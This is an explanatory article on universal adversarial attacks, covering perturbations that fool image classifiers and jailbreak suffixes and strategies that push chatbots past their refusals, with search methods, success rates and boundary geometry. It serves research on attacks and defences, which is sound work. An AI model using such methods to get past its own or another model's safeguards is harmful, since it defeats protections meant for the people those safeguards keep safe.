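# Why a handful of examples suffices to find attacks that generalize across inputs

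## What is a universal attack, and what does it mean to need few examples?

A universal attack on a machine-learning model is one fixed change to the input that causes the same kind of failure on most inputs. The change can be a faint pattern added to every picture given to a program that labels photographs, or a string of characters pasted after every request to a chatbot. Attackers and researchers usually find such a change by automated search on a set of examples, called the search set, and then test it on held-out inputs that were not used in the search.

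The search set can be small. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used 500 photographs to compute a pattern that changed an image classifier's answer on more than 30% of photographs not used in the search. Later searches have worked with a few dozen examples, or even one. This is surprising because a pattern for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of about 150,000 numbers. Someone who tunes that many numbers to fit only 500 examples should ordinarily expect the result to work on those examples and few others.

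### One image or most images

Universal attacks came after adversarial examples, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that they could change a network's prediction for a test image almost arbitrarily with an alteration too small to see. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use the standard illustration of a photograph of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to a person but gets a different label from the network. The attacker computes the change for that one photograph and must solve the problem again, with full knowledge of the model, for the next one. With a universal perturbation, the image version of a universal attack, the attacker solves the problem once and then adds the same small vector to each image.

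Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this exact. Treat an image x as a list of numbers drawn from some distribution μ of natural images, and write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. A vector v is universal if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

The first condition caps the size of v. In their main experiments, ξ was 2,000 and the average image had a length of about 50,000, limiting v to about 4% of that length. The second condition sets a minimum fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes. With δ = 0.2, v has to change at least 80% of the labels. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by much the same group, calls a vector that meets both conditions (ξ, δ)-universal.

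An input counts as fooled whenever its label changes, even if the classifier had it wrong before and now gets it right. Universality is relative to μ, so a vector that fools a classifier on holiday photographs may do nothing to X-rays. The small norm is meant to keep the change unnoticeable, which works better for photographs than for some other data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) deals with data whose features depend on one another, where even a small change can break a dependency and make the input implausible or easy to detect. The definition doesn't limit how many examples are used to find v.

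### The picture in two dimensions

Most explanations of universal attacks are geometric, and the geometry is easiest to see with two-pixel images. Each image is a point on a sheet of graph paper, with one pixel's brightness measured across and the other's measured up. A classifier with two labels divides the sheet into two regions. The line between them, where the classifier rates both labels as equally likely, is the decision boundary. A change to an image is an arrow on the sheet, with a direction and a length.

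The smallest adversarial perturbation for a point is the shortest arrow from it to the decision boundary. This arrow meets the boundary at right angles, and its direction is the point's normal vector.

If the boundary is perfectly straight, every point has the same normal vector, apart from its sign, so an attacker who measures it at one point knows it for all of them. But as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note in their 2017 analysis, points on opposite sides of the boundary have to move in opposite ways to cross it. If half the points lie on each side, a fixed vector can move at most half of them across, while the same direction, used forwards or backwards as needed, can move them all. They call this a universal direction, to distinguish it from a universal vector.

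Real classifiers have 150,000 dimensions instead of the sheet's two, often a thousand labels, and curved boundaries, so the normal vectors no longer line up exactly. They may still lie close to a subspace, which is the set of all points one can reach by combining a limited set of directions. In a room, for example, a flat plane through the origin is a subspace built from two directions. If a hundred directions out of 150,000 account for most of the normal vectors, the attacker can ignore the rest and look for v inside that subspace.

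Singular values can show whether such a subspace exists. To compute them, we scale the normal vectors of many images to length one and place them side by side in a table. The first singular value measures how strongly the vectors line up with the direction that fits them best. The second does the same for the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. On the graph paper, a hundred arrows along one line give singular values of 10 and 0, while a hundred spread evenly around the circle give two values of about 7.1. When a long list of singular values starts high and drops fast, the vectors lie mostly within the subspace spanned by a few directions.

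### From pictures to requests

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset, and scored each sequence by its average effect over the dataset. This average takes the place of the probability over μ.

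Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to make them comply. The usual tool is an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to a request. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested suffixes on 741 harmful instructions. A separate model graded each answer between 0 and 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. A suffix's universality score is its success rate over the whole list. Most of their suffixes, each found by a search on a single request, worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Under the image definition, a suffix that works on 60% has δ = 0.4. One that works on 2% generalizes a little, but not to most inputs. Universality in text is a matter of degree, and the word can refer to very different scores in different papers.

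The suffix also doesn't need to be invisible, so the length of the string replaces ξ. The distribution μ becomes a written list of requests, sometimes a very short one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the programme's biosafety questions, each from a clean chat. Four answers out of five earn at most a partial award, but the prompt doesn't have to work on any other question. OpenAI (2026) has since raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) defines universal jailbreaks as "consistent attack strategies that work across many queries". This definition covers more than fixed strings, because a strategy's wording can change from one request to the next.

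There is no small step from one token to another, so for text the graph-paper picture has to be applied to activations inside the network, where small steps are possible. An activation is the vector of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer. As Ben-Tov and colleagues explain, a layer takes a token's activation from the layer below and adds one part computed from that activation and another that attention brings in from the tokens up to that point. A suffix can therefore affect the tokens after it only through attention. Activations have directions and subspaces just as images do, and developers already use these directions. Anthropic screens all traffic with a linear probe, which in effect measures how far an activation lies along one chosen direction, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

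### Existence, search and generalization

When the boundary is straight, a universal direction exists, one measurement is enough to find it, and it works for every other point. In real networks these are three separate facts, but people often treat them as one.

Whether a universal attack exists depends on the model and the inputs, not on the attacker's skill. A proof can settle the question without producing an attack. Daniely and Mehalel describe such a case for ordinary adversarial examples, which are each made for one input. Earlier work had proved that convolutional image networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but gave no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel show that, with probability at least 0.95, a single step along the gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) flips the network's decision. For an image of d numbers, the step's length is on the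 order of 1/√d of the image's own length. For 150,000 numbers, that is roughly one part in 390, ignoring constants. For universal perturbations, the 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proves existence by assuming that the decision boundary bends in similar ways near most images. Any explanation of why universal attacks exist must likewise identify something the inputs have in common.

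A failed search for an attack is weak evidence that none exists, because what a search finds depends on the tools used. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that, with targets taken one at a time, two earlier methods hit none of them on a chatbot where a better search hit 88 out of 100.

Generalization is the fact with the small numbers in it. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which concerns neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions, writes the attacker's goal twice. If g(x, v) is the damage that v does on input x, then

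F(v) = the average of g(x, v) over the whole distribution

F̂(v) = the average of g(xᵢ, v) over the N search examples

The attacker wants F to be high but can only optimize F̂. Because the search picks v for its score on those N examples, F̂ will tend to overestimate F, so the test has to use held-out inputs. An attack generalizes when F is also high. The question is why the gap between F̂ and F can stay small when N is 500, or even ten.

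Keeping the three apart also helps in interpreting a negative result. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) used a standard search with ten search examples to look for a universal suffix against a model hardened to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. Even with full access to the model, the search produced a suffix that worked on none of the held-out prompts (the 95% interval runs up to 1.9%). The suffix also worked on none of the ten search examples, so the result is not evidence that a working attack failed to generalize. More examples would probably not have helped, but a better search might have. The result also doesn't show whether a working suffix exists.

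Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026, makes a related distinction. It separately scores a technique's breadth (how many distinct offensive tasks it works on) and its discoverability (how easily an attacker can obtain it). A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on discoverability, however broad it is. The match is loose, because a published technique gets the top discoverability score no matter how hard it was to find.

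### What "few" counts

An example is one input in the search set, and a query is one run of the model. A search that tries a thousand candidate strings on each of ten requests uses ten examples and ten thousand queries, so a search with few examples can still take a lot of time and computation. Each additional request adds computation to every round of the search, and Ben-Tov and colleagues describe searching over many requests at once as standard but computationally intensive.

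How much they differ depends on the attacker's access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker may only be able to send queries. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient for every number in the input in one calculation. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching the output, as *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) does in a search for universal perturbations. The same search set therefore requires many more queries.

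*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that use no images. Some of these build the pattern by disrupting the features that the network computes at several layers. They need a great deal of access to the model but no examples, which shows that the model itself contains information about its weak directions.

Attacks can also be measured by their cost in dollars. The research organisation FAR.AI priced reliable jailbreaks of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. These prices don't show how many examples an attack needs.

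"Generalizes" also has two meanings. *BackWeak* (2025) uses "universality" for success across inputs and "transferability" for success across models. The 2016 image results show the difference. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet, an image network, from 10,000 photographs fooled the network on 80.8% of those photographs and 78.9% of held-out ones. On five other networks, the same perturbation had a fooling rate of 39 to 46%.

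Success across inputs and transfer across models need different explanations. An attack can succeed across inputs only if the model's decision boundary has something in common near different images. Transfer, as NIST interprets it, requires different models to have similar boundaries. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed transfer to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. An attack can have one property without the other. For example, the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013 also fooled networks with different settings and different training data, although each change was made for a single image.

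## How few images does a universal perturbation need?

The number of images needed depends on the network, the search method and the fooling rate the attacker wants. Most measurements come from image networks built between 2012 and 2015. Researchers needed a few thousand images in 2016 to fool several of these networks on more than half of unseen photographs, but only 64 in 2017 and none by 2018. Vision transformers, a newer design, look harder to fool this way, although researchers have tested them much less.

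### One push per image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a perturbation v of zero and go through the search set one image at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. If not, find the smallest extra push that changes the label, starting from the image with v already added.
3. Add this push to v.
4. If v now exceeds the cap ξ, replace it with the nearest vector that meets the cap.

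The search cycles through the images until v fools the network on the target share of the search set. One pass is rarely enough, because step 4 weakens earlier pushes and a push that fools the network on one image can undo the effect on another. Step 2 can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm uses a fast approximation called DeepFool.

They ran the search under two caps. One is the limit of 2,000 on the length of v, which step 4 enforces by shortening v. The other limits the change to each number in the image to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and step 4 trims any larger change to 10. Most later work uses the second cap.

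The search chooses each push for a single image and adds the pushes up, without looking for a feature that the images share. If the pushes pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would do little to any other image.

The order of the images also affects which perturbation the search finds. Five runs on GoogLeNet, each with the search set in a different order, gave five different perturbations. Any two of them were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between them. The network therefore has many universal perturbations, which fits a shared subspace better than a single shared direction.

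### From 500 images to 10,000

A perturbation computed from 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on about 79% of held-out images. One computed from 500 images still fooled it on more than 30%, even though at least half of the classes had no image in that set.

With 10,000 images there is almost no overfitting. Across six networks and both caps, the fooling rate on the search set exceeded the held-out rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, and in three cases the held-out rate was slightly higher. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, found similar results with a different method. They used 40,000 search images to train a second network to produce perturbations from random noise, and the gap stayed below 3 points on three ImageNet networks.

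Those are large search sets, though. The published GoogLeNet curve for smaller ones shows only held-out rates, so the low rate at 500 images could mean either that v fitted those images too closely or that v was weak even on them.

The figure of 30% may also be too high. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports only 17% for the original algorithm on GoogLeNet with 500 images, and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 16%. The original algorithm does generalize from few images, but not very well.

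### A random vector from the right subspace

To explain why universal perturbations generalize, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first compared them with random ones. To fool the classifier on a given image, a random vector has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation for that image, where d is the number of dimensions. For most of their photographs, this length is about 20,000, ten times the cap of 2,000 on the universal perturbation's length. If the directions of the decision boundary near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one. It is far shorter, so the directions must be related.

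They then tested this directly on CaffeNet, an early image network, by computing the singular values of the normal vectors of many images. These values fell quickly, while those of random vectors fell slowly, so most of the normal vectors lie close to a small shared subspace.

Next they took the top 100 singular directions, drew a random vector from the subspace that these span, and added it to images that had played no part in computing the subspace. With the length fixed at 2,000 throughout, the fooling rates were:

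- about 10% for a random vector from the whole space
- about 38% for a random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace
- about 85% for the perturbation from the full search

A rough calculation could explain the jump from 10% to 38%. Dividing 20,000 by √d, which is about 390, puts a typical image about 50 units from the boundary. The calculation assumes that the boundary near each image is flat and that every normal vector lies inside the subspace. A random vector from the whole space extends only about 2,000/390, or 5 units, along a given normal vector, which is much too short to reach the boundary. A random vector from the subspace extends about 2,000/√100, or 200 units, which is more than enough, but it points away from the boundary for about half of the images. This simple model therefore allows a rate of up to 50%, and the measured 38% is not far below that.

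The comparison is good evidence that the shared subspace exists and matters. Nobody tuned the second vector to fool anything, and the test images were new, so its advantage over the first must come from the subspace. The comparison doesn't show how many images an attacker would need to find that subspace.

It also leaves the 85% fooling rate largely unexplained. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to the search, which picks the best direction in the subspace, whereas the random draw takes any direction. This is surely part of the explanation, but with two labels, a flat boundary and half the images on each side, even the best fixed vector fools only half of them. The best direction is also not just the average of the individual ones, since the sum of the adversarial perturbations for the whole search set fooled far fewer images at the same length.

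The vector v may exceed the 50% limit because ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so each image has many boundaries around it and v needs to cross only one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most fooled images were given one of a few "dominant" labels, which they suspect occupy large regions of the image space. A vector that points towards such a region could fool many different images. Another possible explanation, covered in the next section, is that the boundaries curve in a similar way near most images. The three fooling rates fit either explanation.

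### The direction that most disturbs a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the vector that most disturbs one hidden layer of the network, without using the decision boundary. They expected the disturbance to carry through to the output and change the label.

Write f(x) for the outputs of a hidden layer when the network processes image x. For a small v,

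f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each output of the layer and one column for each pixel value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that pixel value changes, so J(x) times v approximates how v will change the layer's outputs. For a single image, the v of a given size that produces the largest predicted change is the top singular vector of J(x).

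To get a universal perturbation, they stack the Jacobians of all b search images on top of one another and look for the v that maximizes the total change:

‖J(x₁)v‖^q + ‖J(x₂)v‖^q + … + ‖J(x_b)v‖^q

The exponent q, which also specifies the type of norm, sets how much weight the largest changes get. It was 10 in the main experiments.

For 64 images and one layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up roughly 30 terabytes. The power method avoids writing it out because it only needs the product of the matrix with a vector. Each round multiplies the current vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, and rescales the result. In the method's ordinary form, this strengthens the part of the vector along the top singular vector and weakens the rest.

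Khrulkov and Oseledets' method, using 64 images, gave fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50, measured on 50,000 photographs. Sixteen images gave 56% on VGG-19. The original algorithm reached about 20% on VGG-19 with 128 images, and they estimate from its GoogLeNet curve that it would need about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

A few images are probably enough because layers near the input do similar work on every photograph, mostly detecting edges. The perturbations also look like patterns of edges. If the Jacobians of such a layer are similar across images, then 16 of them have nearly the same top singular vector as 50,000. This fits the experiments, in which layers near the input gave the best perturbations and adding images barely helped.

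Khrulkov and Oseledets's method is limited because it maximizes the disturbance in a layer, which is only a proxy for changed labels. More images just give a better estimate of that proxy. The method's fooling rate on VGG-19 levelled off at about 63%, while the original algorithm's rate started low and kept improving as images were added.

The formula also gives the same total for v and −v, so it can't be used to choose between them. A fooling rate above 50% from a method that doesn't determine the sign is hard to explain with the flat, two-label picture.

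The count of 64 slightly understates how many images are needed. The 60% on VGG-19 is for the best layer, and three others gave 33%, 50% and 52%. Finding the best layer also takes test images.

### More from the same 500 images

Later researchers went back to maximizing the classifier's error and improved the search. The usual approach takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the average error with respect to v, and moves every number in v by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Liu and colleagues pointed out that gradients from small batches vary a lot and that using only the sign discards their size. If one batch gives +0.70 for some pixel and the next gives −0.01, the two steps cancel, even though the first gradient was 70 times larger.

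Larger batches reduce the noise, but the search then tends to settle on a perturbation that generalizes less well. Liu and colleagues take a series of trial steps on small batches, sum the gradients without discarding their magnitudes, and then update the perturbation once using the sign of the sum. With 500 images, this gradient aggregation reached 94% on AlexNet and about 90% on two VGG networks.

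In 2025, Zhang and colleagues made the search harder. Before each update of v, they slightly alter both the network's weights and the search images so that the network fits its original labels better. The perturbation then has to fool the altered network on the altered images, so it depends less on the details of the 500 images.

Held-out fooling rates on three older networks, all with a cap of 10 per number, show how much the search matters:

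| Search method | Images | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, run by Liu and colleagues | 500 | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| Ordinary gradient search, run by Liu and colleagues | 500 | 42% | 76% | 23% |
| Gradient aggregation, Liu and colleagues | 500 | 68% | 89% | 52% |
| Harder search, Zhang and colleagues | 500 | 88% | 97% | 84% |
| Harder search, Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 93% | 98% | 93% |

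Small differences in fooling rate between papers don't mean much, since Zhang and colleagues got 43% rather than 52% when they ran gradient aggregation themselves on ResNet-152. But the rise from 19% to 84%, with the number of images fixed at 500, is far too large to be noise. That many images had always been enough for a strong attack on ResNet-152, but the early searches failed to find it. With the 2025 method, using 20 times as many images adds 9 points on ResNet-152 and about 1 on VGG-19. Both groups found that the fooling rate stops rising once the search set passes a certain size.

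The attacker needs more computing time to make up for the missing images. On VGG-16, the search by Zhang and colleagues took 2 hours and 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for the ordinary gradient search.

Changing the kind of attack also helps. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) combines an additive perturbation with very slight shifts in pixel positions, using the same shifts in every image. With this attack, 500 images were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 60% of held-out photographs, and 1,000 on about 80%.

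### No images at all

The early methods that used no photographs were weak. Hayes and Danezis tested one designed to produce strong activations in every layer of the network. With it, ImageNet networks mislabeled 34 to 41% of photographs, compared with 22 to 29% of unaltered ones.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, got much better results. Like their predecessors, they push up the network's activations and begin with random noise in place of images. But they noticed that a network classifies a half-finished perturbation as if it showed real objects. One network labelled a whole perturbation as a safe, and cropped parts of it as brain coral and a puck. So they cut random pieces out of the perturbation, enlarge them and use them as substitute photographs while the search continues.

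The result fooled five older networks on an average of 90% of images. The rates were 81% on GoogLeNet, 95% on VGG-19 and 86% on ResNet-152. Gradient aggregation with 500 real images had lower rates on all three.

For these networks, the weights already contain most of the information an attacker needs, and photographs mainly help direct the search. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues suggests this is because a universal perturbation dominates the network's prediction, while the photograph underneath behaves somewhat like random noise. If so, it makes sense that actual noise can replace the photograph during the search.

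Attacks that compute a perturbation without images can still depend on images indirectly. The networks were trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, so an attacker who has the weights has a summary of that data, unlike an attacker who can only send queries. Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to choose their method's settings, though not to compute the perturbation.

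### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All the networks so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and relates them through attention. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies in which universal perturbation methods for convolutional networks had limited success on transformers.

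Lee and colleagues tried their data-free method on two networks from 2022. It fooled the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B on 87% of images, but the transformer DeiT3 on only 9.5%. They attribute the low rate on DeiT3 to the method, which they designed around convolutional layers. The perturbation they computed on DeiT3 fooled the five older convolutional networks 43% of the time on average, which supports their explanation. The low rate therefore reflects a failed search, and a method that suits transformers might well succeed.

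Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, ran the Jacobian method on newer networks with 256 images. They used another 5,000 images to choose the layer and the settings. The attack fooled two transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B, on 26% and 31% of images. Those rates are weak, but they fall within the 13% to 50% range for the convolutional networks in the same test.

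A variant that alters only 5% of the pixels, but can change those across the full range of brightness, achieved higher rates of 52.5% on ViT-B and 43% on DeiT-B. These changes are easy to see, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the others. On ViT-B, the altered pixels form a near-regular grid along the seams between patches. Those seams are in the same places in every image the model processes, whatever the image shows. This would give a transformer a weakness shared across images, with a different origin from the edge detectors of a convolutional network.

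How a network is trained may matter as much as its design. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared networks that shared a convolutional design, ResNet50, but were trained in different ways. Under universal perturbations, the most robust network, MoCoV3, lost 38% of its accuracy, the one trained on labelled images lost 50%, and an earlier version of MoCoV3 lost 77%. Replacing the convolutional design with a transformer made MoCoV3 less robust to adversarial attacks overall but made another network, DINO, more robust, so transformers do not seem to resist these attacks as a general rule.

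Universal perturbations also work against vision-language models, which take images together with text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes universal changes to both images and captions that disrupt the matching between them. The researchers computed these changes on CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text. *LAMP* (2026) covers models that accept several images in one prompt. The attack succeeded much more often when two of the images were perturbed than when only one was, and perturbing a third added little. These are counts of perturbed images in the prompt, not of examples used to find the perturbation. Curves like the one for GoogLeNet are hard to find for vision-language models, so it remains unclear whether a few dozen examples would be enough.

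## What shape of decision boundary lets one perturbation work on most inputs?

One perturbation can work on most inputs if the decision boundary curves in the same few directions near those inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued this in 2017 and proved one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones. The theorem for flat boundaries guarantees only a long perturbation, whose sign the attacker has to flip for some images. The theorem for curved boundaries guarantees a much shorter perturbation with a fixed sign, and it suggested an attack that worked with 100 images. Later research supports the idea that images share their sensitive directions, but it's less clear that curvature makes those directions dangerous.

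### If the boundary is flat near each image

The vector r is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an image x, and its direction is the normal vector to the decision boundary. For simplicity, both theorems assume that r has length 1 for every image, so all lengths are multiples of the distance from an image to the boundary.

The flat model puts a straight wall at the end of r, at right angles to it. A vector v reaches the wall if its component along r, written r·v, is at least 1. The model assumes that, for every v up to some length ρ,

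if |r·v| ≥ 1, then x + v or x − v has a different label from x

The theorem also needs the normal vectors to lie close to a shared subspace with m dimensions. The part of each r inside the subspace must have a length of at least 1 − ξ. (Here ξ measures how far the normals stick out of the subspace, and has nothing to do with the earlier cap on the size of v.) If the model holds up to the length below, there is a universal direction v with

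‖v‖ ≤ √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

where e is about 2.718. For at least 1 − δ of the images, either adding v or subtracting it changes the label.

The proof starts with a single image and a random vector drawn from the shared subspace and scaled to the length in the formula. In m dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically about 1/√m of its length. The formula makes the vector long enough for its component along r to reach 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. This is true for every image, so the average success rate over all images and all random vectors is also at least 1 − δ. Some vector must do at least as well as the average, and that vector is the universal direction v.

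Suppose we want to cover 80% of the images (δ = 0.2) and the normals lie entirely inside the subspace (ξ = 0). The formula gives a length of about 82 for m = 100 and about 261 for m = 999. A linear classifier with 1,000 labels has m = 999, because the normals to its boundaries are differences between 1,000 weight vectors, and these differences span 999 dimensions.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for flat boundaries, random noise needs a length of about √d, or 388 for these photographs. Comparing this directly with the theorem's 82 and 261 understates the benefit of a shared subspace, because 388 is a typical length, while the theorem's figures include a safety factor of about 8 to cover 80% of the images. Setting m = d in the theorem's formula gives about 3,200, which is 39 times the 82 needed with a shared subspace of 100 dimensions.

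Even so, the bound is too weak to explain the attacks. By the previous section's estimate, the universal perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on about 85% of photographs was only about 40 times as long as the typical distance to the boundary. The theorem's bound is twice that, at 82 times the distance, even on the generous assumption that 100 dimensions hold all of the normals. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that for deep networks m is usually larger than the number of labels, which pushes the bound well above 261 for ImageNet.

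Some of the excess comes from a loose inequality in the proof. If we instead treat the component along r as normally distributed, a random vector of length 40 from a 100-dimensional subspace reaches the decision boundary for about 80% of images, in one direction or the other.

A more serious problem is that the absolute value in |r·v| allows either sign, but a universal perturbation has only one. This halves the 80% to 40%, which is close to the 38% that such random vectors achieved on CaffeNet but far below the 85% from the full search.

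### If the boundary bends round each image

In the 2017 analysis, a decision boundary has positive curvature when it bends round the image, as the side of a round tent bends round someone standing inside. A person a metre from the canvas will soon hit it by walking sideways in either direction, whereas they could walk alongside a long straight wall without ever touching it.

The curved model replaces the flat wall with a quadratic surface. Its shape depends on the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the difference between two labels' scores bends. With α as a scaling constant, the model assumes that, for every v up to length ρ,

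if (v − r)ᵀH(v − r)/α + r·(v − r) ≥ 0, then x + v has a different label from x

The published condition has ≤, but the proof requires ≥, so the condition here uses ≥. When H is zero, it reduces to r·v ≥ 1, which is the condition for a flat boundary without the absolute value.

Next, suppose there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary bends round almost every image. More exactly, for all but a share β of the directions in the subspace, the curvature must be at least κ everywhere in the plane containing that direction and r. Then there is a single vector v with

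‖v‖ ≤ √(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least 1 − δ − β of the images. The logarithm is the natural one.

The proof again draws a random vector from the subspace and averages over images. Let w be the random direction, scaled to length 1, and ρ the length of the perturbation. Under the curvature assumption, the label changes whenever

κρ² + κ − 1 + ρ(1 − 2κ)(r·w) ≥ 0

In a subspace with many dimensions, r·w is usually close to zero, so the perturbation runs almost parallel to the decision boundary. If r·w is zero, a perturbation of length 1/√κ is more than enough to cross the boundary, because the boundary curves around the input. The other part of the bound allows for random draws that point away from the nearest part of the boundary.

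In the flat model, extra dimensions raise the bound on the vector's length, because the vector must have a component along r and a randomly drawn vector spreads its length over more directions. In the curved model, extra dimensions lower the bound, because the vector doesn't need that component. The theorem for the curved model therefore includes no assumption about how the normals line up.

For m = 100, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.25, the two parts of the bound are 0.98 and 2, so a vector about 3 times as long as the distance to the boundary is enough. A drawing confirms this. In the plane of r and w, the condition confines the image's label to a disc of radius 1/(2κ) = 2, with the image one unit inside the edge. The far edge is 3 units away, so a step slightly longer than that leaves the disc in any direction. (The paper gives the radius as 1/κ, which follows the usual definition of curvature but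 doesn't match its own formula.)

A κ of 0.25 is very high, though, because κ can't exceed 0.5. Above that, the disc's radius would be below 1, and some other part of the boundary would be nearer to the image than r. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues mention the same general limit in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). A κ of only about 0.008 gives a bound of about 40, the length of the CaffeNet perturbation in these units. Quite gentle bending could therefore explain the real attacks, if most images share it and it continues far enough from the nearest boundary point.

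### A universal perturbation from 100 Hessians

Since the proof draws v at random, it also suggests a way to make universal perturbations. Anyone who can find the subspace can pick vectors from it without searching further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes:

1. For each of 100 training images, find the nearest boundary point and compute the Hessian there, keeping only the directions that run along the boundary.
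2. Average the 100 Hessians.
3. Take the m eigenvectors of the average with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the boundary bends most strongly round the images on average.
4. Draw a random vector from the subspace that they span and scale it to a fixed length.

They set the length of the random vectors to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools the network on most images. With a small m, these vectors fooled nearly 85% of unseen images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the original search needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well.

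They also drew random vectors from a subspace built from the normal vectors, and these fooled fewer images than random vectors from the curved subspace. Only the subspace differed, so this comparison is the best evidence that curvature contributes something beyond the alignment of the normals.

Cross-sections of the boundary support the same conclusion. The original search uses no information about curvature, yet on both LeNet and CaffeNet it found perturbations along directions in which the boundary bends sharply around the image, whereas the boundary looked almost flat in random directions.

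The attacker uses only 100 images but extracts far more information from each one, which requires full access to the model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its normal vector does too, but its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries.

The experiment also tests less than the theorem assumes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed on 1,000 unseen images that the average curvature in the subspace was positive at the nearest boundary point. The theorem requires a minimum curvature in nearly all directions of the subspace, for nearly all images, and a boundary that stays inside the quadratic surface over the whole length of v. The researchers also didn't use a measured κ to compare the predicted length with the actual one. The recipe's success is a good reason to take the curved model seriously, but it doesn't confirm the bound.

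Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) make a similar criticism in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*. They note that the curvature conditions depend on each image's nearest boundary point, which they consider hard to check in practice.

### Many perturbations, and some that transfer

If universal perturbations are more or less random vectors from a shared subspace, a network should have many of them, and they should look different. Two perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew from the curved subspace had a cosine similarity below 0.1, similar to what they got by running their original search on reordered images. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about that size.

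This diversity would explain why retraining a network on perturbed images did little to protect it in their earlier work. The network can learn to resist the perturbations in its training set and still be weak in the subspace's other directions, since a 100-dimensional subspace has room for 100 perturbations at right angles to one another.

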